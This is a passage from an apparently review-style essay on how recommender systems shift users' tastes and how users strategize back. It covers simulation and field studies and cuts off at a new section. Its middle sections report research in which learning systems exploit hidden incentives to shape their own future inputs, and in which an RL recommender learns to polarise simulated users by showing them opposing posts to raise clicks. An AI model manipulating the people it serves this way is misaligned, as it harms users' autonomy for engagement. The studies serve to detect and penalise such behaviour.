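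Lankireddy and colleagues prove a general version, in which taste can settle in only one place when *a* is below a threshold. The threshold is exactly 1 in the two-video case, but in general it is conservative, so there may still be only one place to settle above it. In a three-item example they simulated, the threshold is also 1, yet users with different starting tastes still ended up with the same tastes at *a* = 7 and with different ones only at *a* = 8. How fast tastes change relative to the system's learning affects the path they take but not where they can settle.

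Neither setting preserves people's original tastes. A system that exploits heavily sorts people into groups, each attached to one item, which the paper identifies with filter bubbles, while one that explores heavily moves everyone's taste to the average of the catalogue. For example, if most of the catalogue is pop music, a jazz lover's taste will move towards pop.

### Learning tastes by making them simpler

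The system's estimate of a single user's taste can still end up correct, even though the algorithm assumes that the taste never changes, because the estimate and the taste can converge to the same point.

This is harder with many users, because the system predicts everyone's taste with a single linear formula from a short list of each user's features, such as age and location. These features may be too few to give everyone a correct prediction.

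The paper gives two conditions under which it can. The first is that there are as many features as users and no user's features are a combination of other users' features. The system can then fit each person individually. The second is easy to meet with any number of users, because it is enough to add a feature that equals 1 for everybody. The formula can then represent a taste that all users share.

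The proof for this second condition relies on a steady state in which everyone likes the same things. It shows that a population can reach this state, not that every population will. In a simulation of 100 users with random features, about 70 came to share the same favourite item. When the features met the condition, all 100 did. The system had learned to predict its users' preferences correctly, but this had become easy because the users had become alike.

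People can also affect one another through the system without meeting. In another simulation, two users had almost identical features but different tastes. When one accounted for only 2 per cent of visits, the system treated her like the other user, and her taste shifted toward the other user's. When both visited often, the system learned to tell them apart, and their tastes stayed different.

### The same feed under different psychologies

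If a platform shows everyone random content, all users move towards the average of the catalogue under the exposure rule. Dean and Morgenstern describe a proof by Hązła and colleagues that, under biased assimilation, the same random content eventually splits the population into two opposed camps. Since the platform's policy is identical in both cases, a prediction that random content will unite or divide people depends on assumptions about their psychology.

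*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) argues that modellers should start from effects psychologists have measured. It illustrates three with the example of a woman who doesn't care for sport but keeps getting sports videos.

- Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. She gradually warms to sport. The equation is Lankireddy and colleagues' rule with a fixed sensitivity.
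- Operant conditioning is the tendency to repeat what has been rewarding. In the authors' version, she compares each video with an expectation that depends on her past tastes. She moves towards sport if the video is better than she expected, and away from it if it is worse.
- Hedonic adaptation is the tendency for pleasure or displeasure to fade until a person returns to her usual level. She ends up as indifferent to sport as she began, whatever the platform does.

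Each effect would call for a different recommender. If people come to like what is familiar, a system can get a user to like a type of item by continuing to recommend it. If people adapt to what they are shown, repetition has no lasting effect, and fears of a permanent change in taste are misplaced. If people judge by comparison, the order of items matters, because a video that a user would normally rate 6 out of 10 will seem better after several 4s than after several 8s.

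Adaptation also corresponds to a negative *k* in Jiang and colleagues' equation, where interest settles down. Whether the loop degenerates therefore depends on which effect is stronger, and both may affect the same person. For example, a listener could tire of a song within a minute but like it more a month later.

Curmei and colleagues also suggest simulating a model and checking whether the result is believable. They think real people are unlikely to choose a single type of content nearly all the time. The users in the table who reach a perfect match with one item, and then presumably want nothing else, seem unrealistic by this standard. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people soon get bored with very similar recommendations, but their rule leaves this effect out.

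### How much of this rests on data?

Mere exposure has the most evidence behind it. Curmei and colleagues cite a review of about 200 studies from the three decades after psychologists first described the effect. Many of those studies used meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters shown to people who couldn't read them. An experiment with pictures of invented products is closer to a real feed. Each extra viewing raised a product's rated attractiveness by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the display drew attention to the product's unfamiliarity. The effect may depend on how items are presented, which the equation leaves out.

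The evidence for hedonic adaptation covers things that recommender systems deliver, but only over short periods. On a 100-point scale, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points between ten seconds and one minute in, and their enjoyment of a painting fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. These drops are large, but they may have no bearing on what someone likes a year later.

Operant conditioning is well documented, mostly in animals, but it describes behaviour. A rat can learn to press a button for food without coming to like the button. Curmei and colleagues concede that treating operant conditioning as a change in preference is an extra assumption. They also don't claim that any of their equations would fit data from a real recommender system, and say that each would need testing first.

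The other rules have less direct support. Dean and Morgenstern take biased assimilation from models of opinion and prove its consequences, but do not test it on users. Biased assimilation seems more plausible for politics, where people argue back against what they see, than for cooking videos. Jiang et al. and Lankireddy et al. test their models only on simulated users. In their experiment, Kalimeris et al. changed what people saw but did not measure whether people's preferences drifted.

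According to Jiang and colleagues, the main obstacle is that interest is hidden. They cite a study of MovieLens, a film-rating site, in which the range of films people were recommended and watched narrowed over time. Every rule that makes tastes narrow would predict this, but so would the feedback loops in the previous section, even if tastes never changed. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to give similar people different recommendations for some weeks, then offer them all the same films, unranked and with no recommendations, and see whether they still chose differently.

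## When does a learning algorithm gain from changing its users?

Most of the systems in the previous section changed people's tastes by accident. But in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that an algorithm designed to maximise clicks learns to change people's preferences so that their clicks become easier to predict. He said that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so such algorithms push users towards extremes, and he counted the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

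Evidence that a system changes people's tastes doesn't show that it gains from the change or has learned to cause it. A feed of random videos might change tastes without gaining anything. A system can also stand to gain from a change that it never learns to bring about. Suppose a man clicks on 40 per cent of gardening videos and 20 per cent of crash videos, but a week of crash videos would raise the second figure to 60 per cent. Showing him crashes for that week would get more clicks in the long run, but a system trained only to get the next click will keep showing him gardening. X's ranking model, for example, learns to predict immediate responses, so its training doesn't reward it for a later change in someone's tastes.

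### Incentives that training hides

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms that cause a "distributional shift" by changing the data they will later receive. A news recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can score better by improving its predictions, by changing what readers like so that they are easier to predict, or by driving away readers it predicts badly. These shifts aren't always bad. A good collision alarm makes drivers brake, which prevents some of the crashes it predicts.

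They call an incentive present if causing the shift would improve the algorithm's score, and absent if it wouldn't. A present incentive is hidden if the algorithm wouldn't learn to act on it more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training, and revealed if it would. In practice, an algorithm may still fail to act on a revealed incentive, perhaps because it has too little data to work out which articles drive readers away.

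The simplest experiment has no users. At each step, a program predicts two random numbers, both of which average zero, and is trained to reduce the squared error. It is meant to predict 0 for both. But whenever it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is always 0 at the next step. The table shows the average errors if both numbers normally have a variance of 1.

| Predictions | Error on first number | Error on second number | Total |
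|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 and 0.51, at the first step | 1 | 1.26 | 2.26 |
| 0 and 0.51, at every later step | 0 | 1.26 | 1.26 |

Predicting 0.51 adds 0.26 to the current error and reduces the error at the next step by 1. Ordinary training adjusts the program to reduce its current error, which always falls as the second prediction moves towards 0. It doesn't link the later reduction to the prediction that caused it. Programs trained this way almost never learned to increase the current error to reduce the next one.

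The researchers then added population-based training, a method that trains many copies of a program at once. After a set number of steps, it replaces the worst-scoring 20 per cent with copies of the best-scoring 20 per cent and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. A program that happens to predict more than 0.5 for the second number gets an easy first number, so it scores well and gets copied. The measure of success had not changed, and each program still learned only from its current error. Yet programs in large populations often ended up making the second prediction high to get an easy first number, and this became more common with larger populations and more frequent selection.

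A second experiment tests whether making a system myopic solves the problem. An agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more at the current step, but an agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per step and one that always defects averages −0.5. An agent with a discount factor of zero values only the current reward, so it should defect, but population-based training often produced agents that cooperated.

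Some agents cooperated even without a population. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it. Even with the discount factor at zero, which makes the algorithm ignore future rewards, it learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, though only with a particular starting history. Because an agent tends to repeat its moves, its records of defecting come mostly from spells of defection, when each move earns −0.5, and its records of cooperating come mostly from spells of cooperation, when each move earns 0. Cooperation can then look as good as defection.

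The paper's remedy, context swapping, moves each program to a different copy of the environment at every step. A program that predicts 0.51 then makes the first number easy for the next program to arrive, so it gains no advantage over its rivals. Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training in both experiments. In the worst case, with ten agents and selection at every step, agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

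Context swapping failed in a third experiment, which simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing a reader an article always increased interest in its topic among readers of that type, and readers who liked the top article became more likely to return. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the mix of readers and their interests faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of reader usually made up almost the whole audience. When the two methods were compared at the same accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only above 60 per cent accuracy.

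Krueger and colleagues think swapping was unsuitable here because the copies of the site diverge. In the first two experiments, the best behaviour is the same in every copy, so a program can move between them without relearning. The simulated sites start with identical readers, but the readers soon differ from site to site, and predictions that suit one site may not suit the next. Swapping mainly made ordinary training less effective, and it had little effect on how much readers changed under population-based training. Even removing the incentive completely would have left some change, because every article shown on this site strengthens an interest.

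### User tampering

Reinforcement learning with a discount factor above zero does not need an outer selection process, because it accounts for later rewards by design. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) uses the term "user tampering" for when such a system manipulates users' opinions to increase their long-term engagement.

They illustrate the problem with two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob's friends appear in the cover photos. The system has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Their hidden opinions therefore affect what happens next, and recommendations may in turn affect those opinions:

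```
recommendation ───► click now ─────► reward now
      │
      ▼
hidden opinions ──► later clicks ──► later reward
```

Designers want the system to earn rewards along the top row, but the lower path gives it another way to earn them. Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering "learnable" if changing someone's opinions would increase the expected reward. They say that a system exploits tampering only if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations had no effect on opinions. Under this demanding test, a system that shows angry videos because they get clicks today would not count as exploiting tampering, even if the videos made people angrier, because it would show the same videos in both worlds.

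To test whether an algorithm would learn to tamper, they simulated a system that shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The system receives one point per click. It has access to the number of posts it has shown from each source and the number the user clicked on, but not to the user's opinions. The "strong left" user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing post.

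The simulation assumes that seeing the other side's posts makes partisans more partisan. Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, her chance of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum chance of 75 per cent. Suppose the factor is always 1.1, and the system shows the strong left user some right-wing posts and then only left-wing posts.

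| Right-wing posts shown first | Later chance of clicking on a left-wing post | Expected clicks from 30 posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 12.0 |
| 3 | 53% | 14.7 |
| 7 | 75% | about 18 |
| 12 | 75% | 14.7 |

Showing the first right-wing post immediately loses 0.3 expected clicks, so a myopic system would never show it. But the post also adds 0.04 to the chance of a click on every later left-wing post, so showing it increases total expected clicks if at least eight such posts follow.

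Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning system with a discount factor of 0.999 on five simulated users, then tested it 10,000 times on each. With left-wing users, it mostly showed left-wing and centrist posts for the first quarter of the session, which revealed their leanings, then mostly right-wing posts in the second quarter and left-wing posts in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist, whose opinions it couldn't change, it mostly showed centrist posts. It used the same strategies with partisan users who weren't in the training set.

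A much cruder system earned a similar reward. It chose the first ten posts at random, then always chose the source with the best response so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because their system learned to tamper even though a safer policy would have done about as well. But ten random posts include more than three from the opposing side on average. With a factor of 1.1, these would raise the strong left user's chance of clicking from 40 to about 55 per cent. Some of the crude system's reward may therefore also have come from polarising users, though by accident.

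They also considered remedies for a related problem, in which a system interferes with its own reward function. Most don't apply here, because the system changes the user, while a click always earns one point. One remedy that might apply is to reward recommendations for the engagement they would have got if the user's tastes hadn't changed. But people's tastes also change for other reasons, so a woman who took up politics on her own would keep getting recommendations chosen for her old tastes.

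### Penalising changes in taste

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that platforms estimate how a new recommender would change people's tastes before launching it, and penalise large changes during training.

The estimate starts from records of what users saw and what they picked. A neural network predicts a user's current preferences from her history. No one can observe those preferences, so the researchers assume a rule for how preferences turn into choices, and train the network until the choices it implies match the recorded ones. They can then simulate the new recommender offering her a list of items. The model predicts her choice, which is added to her history before the next list. Repeating this gives an estimate of how her preferences would change. The impossibility results on biases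 and preferences explain why the method needs an assumed rule. In the researchers' tests, a somewhat inaccurate rule made the estimates only slightly worse.

The penalty works by judging each item from three points of view: the tastes the user has developed under the new system, the tastes she started with, and those she would have developed with random recommendations. Suppose a system has turned a folk fan into a metal fan. A metal song might score 0.9 by her new tastes, −0.2 by her original ones and 0.1 by the random standard, for a total of 0.8. A folk song that scored 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5 would have a total of 1.8, so the system would do better by recommending folk. (Which preferences ought to count is a separate question. These two extra standards are only rough guides to what is safe.)

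Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users who gradually adopt tastes that they expect the system to satisfy. Users with certain tastes also chose more consistently than others, so a recommender could gain by leading people towards those tastes. The table shows the results for each system when trained directly on the simulated users, using the users' true preferences.

| | Myopic | Reinforcement learning | Myopic, penalised | Reinforcement learning, penalised |
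|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, by current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, reinforcement learning got the most engagement, but users ended up with items that had slightly negative value by their original tastes. The myopic system moved tastes in the same direction, though less far. With the penalty, reinforcement learning had by far the highest total, as expected, because it was trained to maximise that total. The penalty reduced its engagement by 30 per cent, though the paper describes the reduction as slight. Its engagement was only about 8 per cent lower than the unpenalised myopic system's, so a platform that hadn't yet adopted reinforcement learning would lose less by adopting the penalised version.

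A platform wouldn't know its users' true preferences, so the researchers also trained systems using only the estimated model. When they checked the penalised system against the true preferences, it scored 15.52, almost as high as before. The estimates were less reliable for the unpenalised system, where a warning was most needed. They put its total at 7.17, more than twice its true score of 3.36, but still ranked the two systems correctly.

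### Would a real system find such a lever?

The researchers built a way to influence users into all these simulations. On Krueger and colleagues' news site, showing an article always increases interest in its topic. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite research in which exposure to opposing views on social media made people more polarised, but they concede that their version is greatly simplified. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would manipulate preferences, and that not every real setting has to be like this. The experiments show that algorithms can find a way to influence users if one exists and is strong enough.

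Even if a recommender can change its users' tastes, the effect might be too weak for its learning algorithm to detect. People's clicks vary widely for reasons unrelated to the feed, and one recommendation probably has a tiny effect on someone's tastes next month compared with its effect on whether they click now. Kasirzadeh and Evans's system could also train on as many simulated users as it needed, whereas a platform has to be careful about experimenting on its customers.

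Platforms therefore often train new systems on the records of older ones, which can bias the new ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, in which the old system showed the least valuable items most often. A new system that learns from these records without correction favours the middle items. The new system finds the best item if training gives more weight to choices that it would make more often than the old system did, much like the earlier correction for exposure.

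The weight of a series of recommendations is the product of these individual weights. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) uses such products to train a recommender from recorded sequences. If the new system were twice as likely as the old one to make each choice in a sequence, a sequence of five choices would have a weight of 2⁵ = 32, and a sequence of thirty would have a weight of more than a billion. A few unusual histories could then determine what the system learned. This makes it hard to discover from old records that thirty posts in a particular order polarise people. A system that counts rewards only until the end of a session would also gain nothing from a change in taste that takes a month.

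### Reinforcement learning at YouTube and Facebook

Some platforms have deployed reinforcement learning. According to The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019), researchers at Google Brain, then an artificial-intelligence division of Google, noticed that YouTube's recommender tended to show people the same kinds of video until they got bored. They built a system called Reinforce to keep people watching longer by expanding their tastes. Minmin Chen, one of the researchers, said in a talk that it had raised views across the site by nearly 1 per cent and was YouTube's most successful launch in two years. She also said it could "really lead the users toward a different state".

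YouTube confirmed that it used reinforcement learning but disputed that the launch was its most successful. It also gave a different purpose, which was to make recommendations more accurate by reducing the system's bias towards popular videos. The ten-item example shows how the method could do that. Chen's remark is ambiguous because "state" is a technical term in reinforcement learning and can refer to a user's recent viewing record. She may have meant only that people would watch different things.

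Even on the more worrying reading, this case differs from Russell's prediction that algorithms would make people more predictable, because Reinforce was meant to interest them in more kinds of video. A platform can apparently gain from broadening tastes as well as narrowing them. Broadening tastes might still lead some viewers to extreme material, as the newspaper suggests. YouTube denied this and said its own tests showed that people who watched an extreme video got more moderate recommendations on average, but it declined to share the data.

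Kasirzadeh and Evans also report that Facebook had begun to use reinforcement learning, citing papers on a general platform for it and on how often to deliver products to users. Facebook at least experimented with using the platform for notifications. A system that decides whether to send someone a notification could affect her habits, but it has much less scope to change her opinions than one that chooses what she reads. None of these accounts measures a change in taste. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

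### Can product testing do the same job?

A platform with entirely myopic algorithms might still select for influence over users, because its staff test new versions and keep those that perform best. This could happen without any engineer intending to change users' tastes or knowing that they had changed. The testing process resembles the outer loop of population-based training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a recommender that improved this way, with each version becoming the baseline for testing the next. The New York Times reports that YouTube makes many small changes a year.

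Whether a test favours a version that changes its users depends on how long the test runs and who sees each version. Suppose version B gets 1 per cent fewer clicks than version A in the first week, but changes its users' tastes so that it gains half a percentage point on A each week.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B compared with A | −1% | −0.5% | 0 | +0.5% | +1% | +1.5% |

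A two-week test would lead the platform to reject B, but a six-week test would show an average gain of 0.25 per cent. If the platform instead reassigned users at random every week, both versions would benefit equally from the changed tastes, and B would look 1 per cent worse throughout. This is a form of context swapping, and it might work better here than on the simulated news site because both versions would always serve similar groups of users. But it would also hide good long-term effects, such as people gradually discovering music they love, and detecting such effects is a common reason for running longer tests.

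Product testing probably exerts weaker selection pressure than population-based training. A company can test far fewer versions, each test takes weeks, and small differences are hard to distinguish from noise. Managers can also reject the winning version for other reasons. But the process continues for years, and the tests that companies run to protect users' long-term satisfaction are also the most likely to favor versions that change users' tastes.

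Many versions that win a company's tests would win even if they didn't change users. If angry videos get more clicks from the first day, they will win whether or not they change anyone, and the company can't tell from the resulting feed whether they did. The company could look for versions that start badly and improve only among people who have used them for some time. It would then have to check, with a test like the one at the end of the previous section, that the improvement didn't come from the system learning more about those people.

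## How do users learn from the system, and can they steer it?

Users also learn from recommender systems. People who post find out what gets likes, and people who browse form theories about how the system uses their clicks. Both groups change their behaviour as a result, so the system trains on data from people who have already adapted to it.

### Learning from likes

A rat that gets more food for pressing a lever presses it more often. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested whether likes affect posting in the same way. In their model, a user who waits longer before her next post misses out on likes, but posting in quick succession takes more effort. Suppose that waiting τ days costs her *R* × τ missed likes, where *R* is her average number of likes a day, and that the effort costs her *C*/τ. The total cost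 is lowest when

τ = √(*C*/*R*)

If *C* is 40, someone who averages 10 likes a day should post every two days, and someone who averages 20 should post about every 1.4 days.

The researchers fitted their model to more than a million posts by 4,168 people. About half of these people used Instagram, and the rest used forums on men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening. For about 70 per cent of the Instagram users, the model explained the timing of posts better than one that ignored likes. The gaps between a person's Instagram posts were about 18 per cent (eight hours) shorter when the estimated rate of reward was high than when it was low. On the three forums, they were 8, 16 and 18 per cent shorter.

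Likes may not have caused all of this difference. Someone on holiday might post more often and get more likes because their photographs are better. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. Each post got between 0 and 9 likes in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other, whatever its quality. People waited 10.9 per cent longer between posts in the half with fewer likes. This is good evidence that likes affect how quickly people post, at least over 25 minutes.

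This kind of learning is harder to identify in records from real platforms. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* points out that researchers can measure past rewards in several ways, such as the number of likes on the last post or the average number of likes across the previous day's posts. It isn't obvious which of the resulting patterns reflect learning.

### Learning to be outraged

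Likes can also affect what people say. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues trained software on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as feelings such as anger or disgust at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. They then studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half of these people had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court. The other half, who were less political, had tweeted about United Airlines forcibly removing a passenger from a plane.

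When a user's outraged tweets got twice as many likes and shares as usual one day, she expressed 2 to 3 per cent more outrage the next day she tweeted. The analysis controlled for how often she tweeted, how many followers she had and how people responded to her other tweets. In two experiments on a simulated Twitter, with 240 participants in total, positive feedback also made people more likely to express outrage.

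An increase of 2 to 3 per cent is small. Someone who sent ten outraged tweets a day would send one more every three to five days, and only if the feedback stayed that high. Brady and colleagues argue that such effects could accumulate over time and across a network, but they estimated only the change from one day to the next. The effect was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer, and the researchers suggest that these users had already learned what gets a response. If so, the average understates the effect on newcomers, and the increases probably become smaller with time.

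People also copied those around them. Users in ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage than their own politics would predict, and likes influenced them less.

If a recommender system shows angry posts to more people, the users who write them will tend to get more likes and learn to write more of them, even if no reader comes to prefer such posts. Those users might not feel angrier, since the study measured only what they wrote.

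### Clicking with the future in mind

Recommender systems usually rely on the assumption that a user would respond to an item in the same way whichever algorithm had recommended it. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry question this assumption in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*. It fails if the user is also thinking about what the algorithm will show her next.

Suppose a user would enjoy a cat video, worth 1 point to her, but expects that watching it will fill her next ten recommendations with cats. Those would be worth 0.5 points each, while recommendations from her usual mixture would be worth 0.7 each. Watching the video gives her 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6 points, and skipping it gives her 10 × 0.7 = 7. A user who considers only the current video will watch it, while a strategic user will skip it, although both like it equally.

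*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested for such behaviour with a music player the researchers had built. They analysed data from 657 people, who each listened to two five-minute sessions of randomly chosen songs. Half expected personalised recommendations at the end, while the others thought the study was about the general public's taste in music. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, others that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest nothing about how it worked.

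Participants who had heard that likes and dislikes mattered rated an average of 11.7 songs, against 6.4 for those who had heard that listening time mattered. The songs came from the same random pool, so a difference in recommendations can't explain this. People who expected personalised recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, skipped 3.0 more within five seconds and spent less time on each song, as though they were sorting music for the algorithm instead of enjoying it.

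Cen and colleagues argue that a wish to please the researchers can't be the main explanation for participants' behavior, partly because people who had been told about listening time also gave fewer likes and dislikes, which their instructions hadn't mentioned. But if participants were acting only to improve their own recommendations, the information about the algorithm should have had a larger effect on those who expected to receive recommendations, and the researchers found no strong evidence that it did. They suggest that participants assumed from experience that likes matter most. Some may also have been trying to help the algorithm work well, whether or not they would benefit.

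In a survey afterwards, about 47 per cent of participants described deliberately influencing recommendations on the platforms they normally used. This figure is rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers ten times and its results varied widely. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to hear more punk. Another played unwanted YouTube videos and left the room, to keep the system's estimate of their tastes from becoming too certain. Others used private browsing or kept several accounts.

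### Hiding a taste for the mainstream

*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) shows that this kind of behaviour can leave people worse off even when the platform's goals are the same as theirs. In the paper's model, the system shows a new user several kinds of content during a trial period, then uses what she watched to decide what to show her afterwards. The main example has a majority and a minority with different tastes, and mainstream content that both groups like.

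Suppose a minority user likes 90 per cent of both mainstream and minority items. If she watches everything she likes during a short trial, she watches 0.3 items of each kind on average and gains one point per item. The system classifies anyone who watches a minority item as a minority user, and anyone who watches only other items as a majority user. It also classifies anyone who watches nothing as a minority user, because majority users are more likely to watch something. Her later recommendations are worth 1.8 points to her if the system classifies her correctly, and nothing if it doesn't.

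In the model, she has a 26 per cent chance of watching at least one mainstream item and a 74 per cent chance of watching no minority items. If both happen, which has a chance of about 19 per cent, she is put in the majority. Watching mainstream content gains her 0.3 points but loses her 0.19 × 1.8, or about 0.35, so she does better to ignore it, even though she would enjoy nine items in ten.

The paper adds that minority users will watch minority content they don't like. Under the rule above, this would gain them nothing, because the system already classifies them correctly if they ignore mainstream content. It could help them if the system classified people who watched nothing as majority users.

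Both strategies make minority users look more stereotypical than they are. A user cannot make the other members of her group stop disguising their tastes, but Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two groups, she would do at least as well if they stopped, because the system would have a more accurate picture of the group.

One remedy is for the platform to promise that watching mainstream content won't affect later recommendations. Minority users could then watch it freely, but the system would have less evidence about every user and might misclassify some. The platform could also give the minority more weight in its calculations, at some risk to the majority, or choose trial content that is both enjoyable and informative.

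The researchers also surveyed 100 American TikTok users, and nearly 60 per cent said they did something to influence their feeds. About 30 per cent said they would watch different things if TikTok had a private mode. When asked what they would watch to get less make-up content, most chose American football over one alternative and weightlifting over another. More than half explained such choices by whether the content is traditionally for men or for women. This fits the prediction that people who try to steer a system will exaggerate stereotypes. However, the model assumes users know exactly how the system works, while these respondents were guessing.

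### How often must a user refuse?

Users also need self-control to steer the algorithm by refusing recommendations. Shirali (2025) works out how much in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, using a version of the two-system user described earlier. The user's System 2 decides whether to accept a recommendation, and her System 1 decides how long she then stays. The algorithm maximises her time on the service and responds to the pattern of what she accepts and refuses.

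One of his examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works, but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose she always accepts calm music and listens for 10 minutes on average. When she accepts the singer, she listens for 40. If she accepts the singer a fraction *f* of the time, recommending the singer brings the algorithm 40*f* minutes on average. It therefore gets more time from calm music only if 40*f* is less than 10, or

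*f* < expected time on calm music / expected time on the singer = 10/40 = 0.25

| How often she accepts the singer | Average minutes from recommending the singer | Average minutes from recommending calm music | Better choice for the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 10 | Singer |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | Singer |
| 25% | 10 | 10 | Tie |
| 20% | 8 | 10 | Calm music |

If she refuses the singer half the time, she achieves nothing, because the algorithm still does better by recommending the singer. If the singer held her attention for 60 minutes instead of 40, she would have to refuse the singer more than five times in six.

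Even this may not be enough, because at the start of a session the algorithm can't distinguish her from people who want the singer (including herself on a free evening). Suppose those people accept both kinds of music and listen for the same lengths of time, and the algorithm considers only the next response. It will then start with calm music only if people who want calm music account for more than three-quarters of sessions, even if they always refuse the singer.

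Otherwise it starts with the singer, and she has to refuse in order to reveal what she wants. Suppose the singer is worth 4 points to her and calm music 5. If she refuses once, she gets nothing now and 5 points from each later recommendation. If she accepts, she gets 4 points every time. Shirali proves that refusing is worthwhile only if

her horizon > value of calm music / (value of calm music − value of the singer) = 5/(5 − 4) = 5

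Her horizon is roughly the number of recommendations she looks ahead, or 1/(1 − γ), where γ is her discount factor. If it is shorter than five, she accepts the singer every time, and the algorithm gets no evidence that she wanted something else. If the singer were worth 4.9 points, her horizon would have to exceed 50 for her to turn the singer down. With a shorter horizon, she would lose only 0.1 points each time she accepted, but the losses would continue for as long as she used the service.

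### A button that costs something

Shirali then adds a button the user can press to show she doesn't want an item. Pressing it is a small nuisance, which makes it a costly signal, so in the model users press it only if they want the algorithm to change course. The user can now reveal what she wants without refusing the singer every time. But she still has to refuse about three-quarters of the time, or the algorithm would have a reason to keep recommending the singer even after identifying what she wants.

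If pressing the button costs her 0.2 points, her horizon now has to exceed

(5 − (4 × 0.25 − 0.2))/(5 − 4) = 4.2

This is a modest improvement on 5. If the singer held her attention for only 12.5 minutes, the ratio of the two lengths would be 0.8 and the required horizon would fall to 2. The button therefore helps least when one item holds her attention far longer than the other, which is when she most needs help. A platform could do more by letting the button lower an item's score directly, as X does by giving "not interested" a negative weight.

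The model assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has accurate information about how each group behaves. It also treats all users with the same aim as a single player, so when the woman decides to refuse the singer, everyone else who wants calm music refuses too. A real user who changed her behaviour alone would have less influence on what the system learns about people like her.

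### Impulse, preference or instruction?

A click may be an impulse, a preference or an instruction. The man who slowed down for a car crash acted on impulse, someone who plays a song she loves expresses a preference, and the person who clicked "like" on a Blink-182 song they hated was giving the system an instruction. A system that treats all three as signs of enjoyment may recommend the Blink-182 song again. Refusals are just as ambiguous, since the woman at work turns down songs she enjoys.

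This makes product tests harder to interpret. Cen and colleagues point out that a new version of a feed might get more likes because its recommendations are worse and people are using likes to push the system towards something better. A company would normally conclude from the extra likes that people prefer the new version.

Haupt and colleagues suggest relying more on explicit feedback such as likes and follows, because people can give it without changing what they watch. But in the music experiment, hearing a different account of the algorithm changed how people used likes and dislikes more clearly than it changed their other behavior. Publishing a feed's weights could have a similar effect. Someone who reads that X gives copied links a large weight has a reason to copy links she doesn't need, and a copied link would then no longer be the same signal it was when X chose the weight.

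Strategic behaviour can also be more informative than spontaneous behaviour. When the woman refuses the singer, she tells the system what she wants on reflection, which her listening time would not have shown. But only users who look far enough ahead do this. The others keep accepting the singer, and their records look the same as those of people who really want the singer.

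## If preferences change, by which ones should the system be judged?

In January, Tom uses a video app for football and cookery, and politics bores him. The app adds some political clips to his recommendations, and he watches a few. By December he watches two hours of political commentary a night, has joined a party and thinks he wasted his thirties on football.

Whether the app served him well depends on which Tom answers. In January he would have been appalled at the prospect of two hours of politics a night. In December he is delighted. Two years later he may have left the party and regret the friends he lost through arguing. And if someone had asked him at any point to think it over calmly, he might have said that he wanted to follow politics, but for half an hour. His earlier, current, later and reflective preferences give different verdicts on the same feed, although nobody disputes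 what he watched. (Readers may also disagree about whether Tom woke up or went off the rails, perhaps depending on the party.)

### Scoring one year by two tastes

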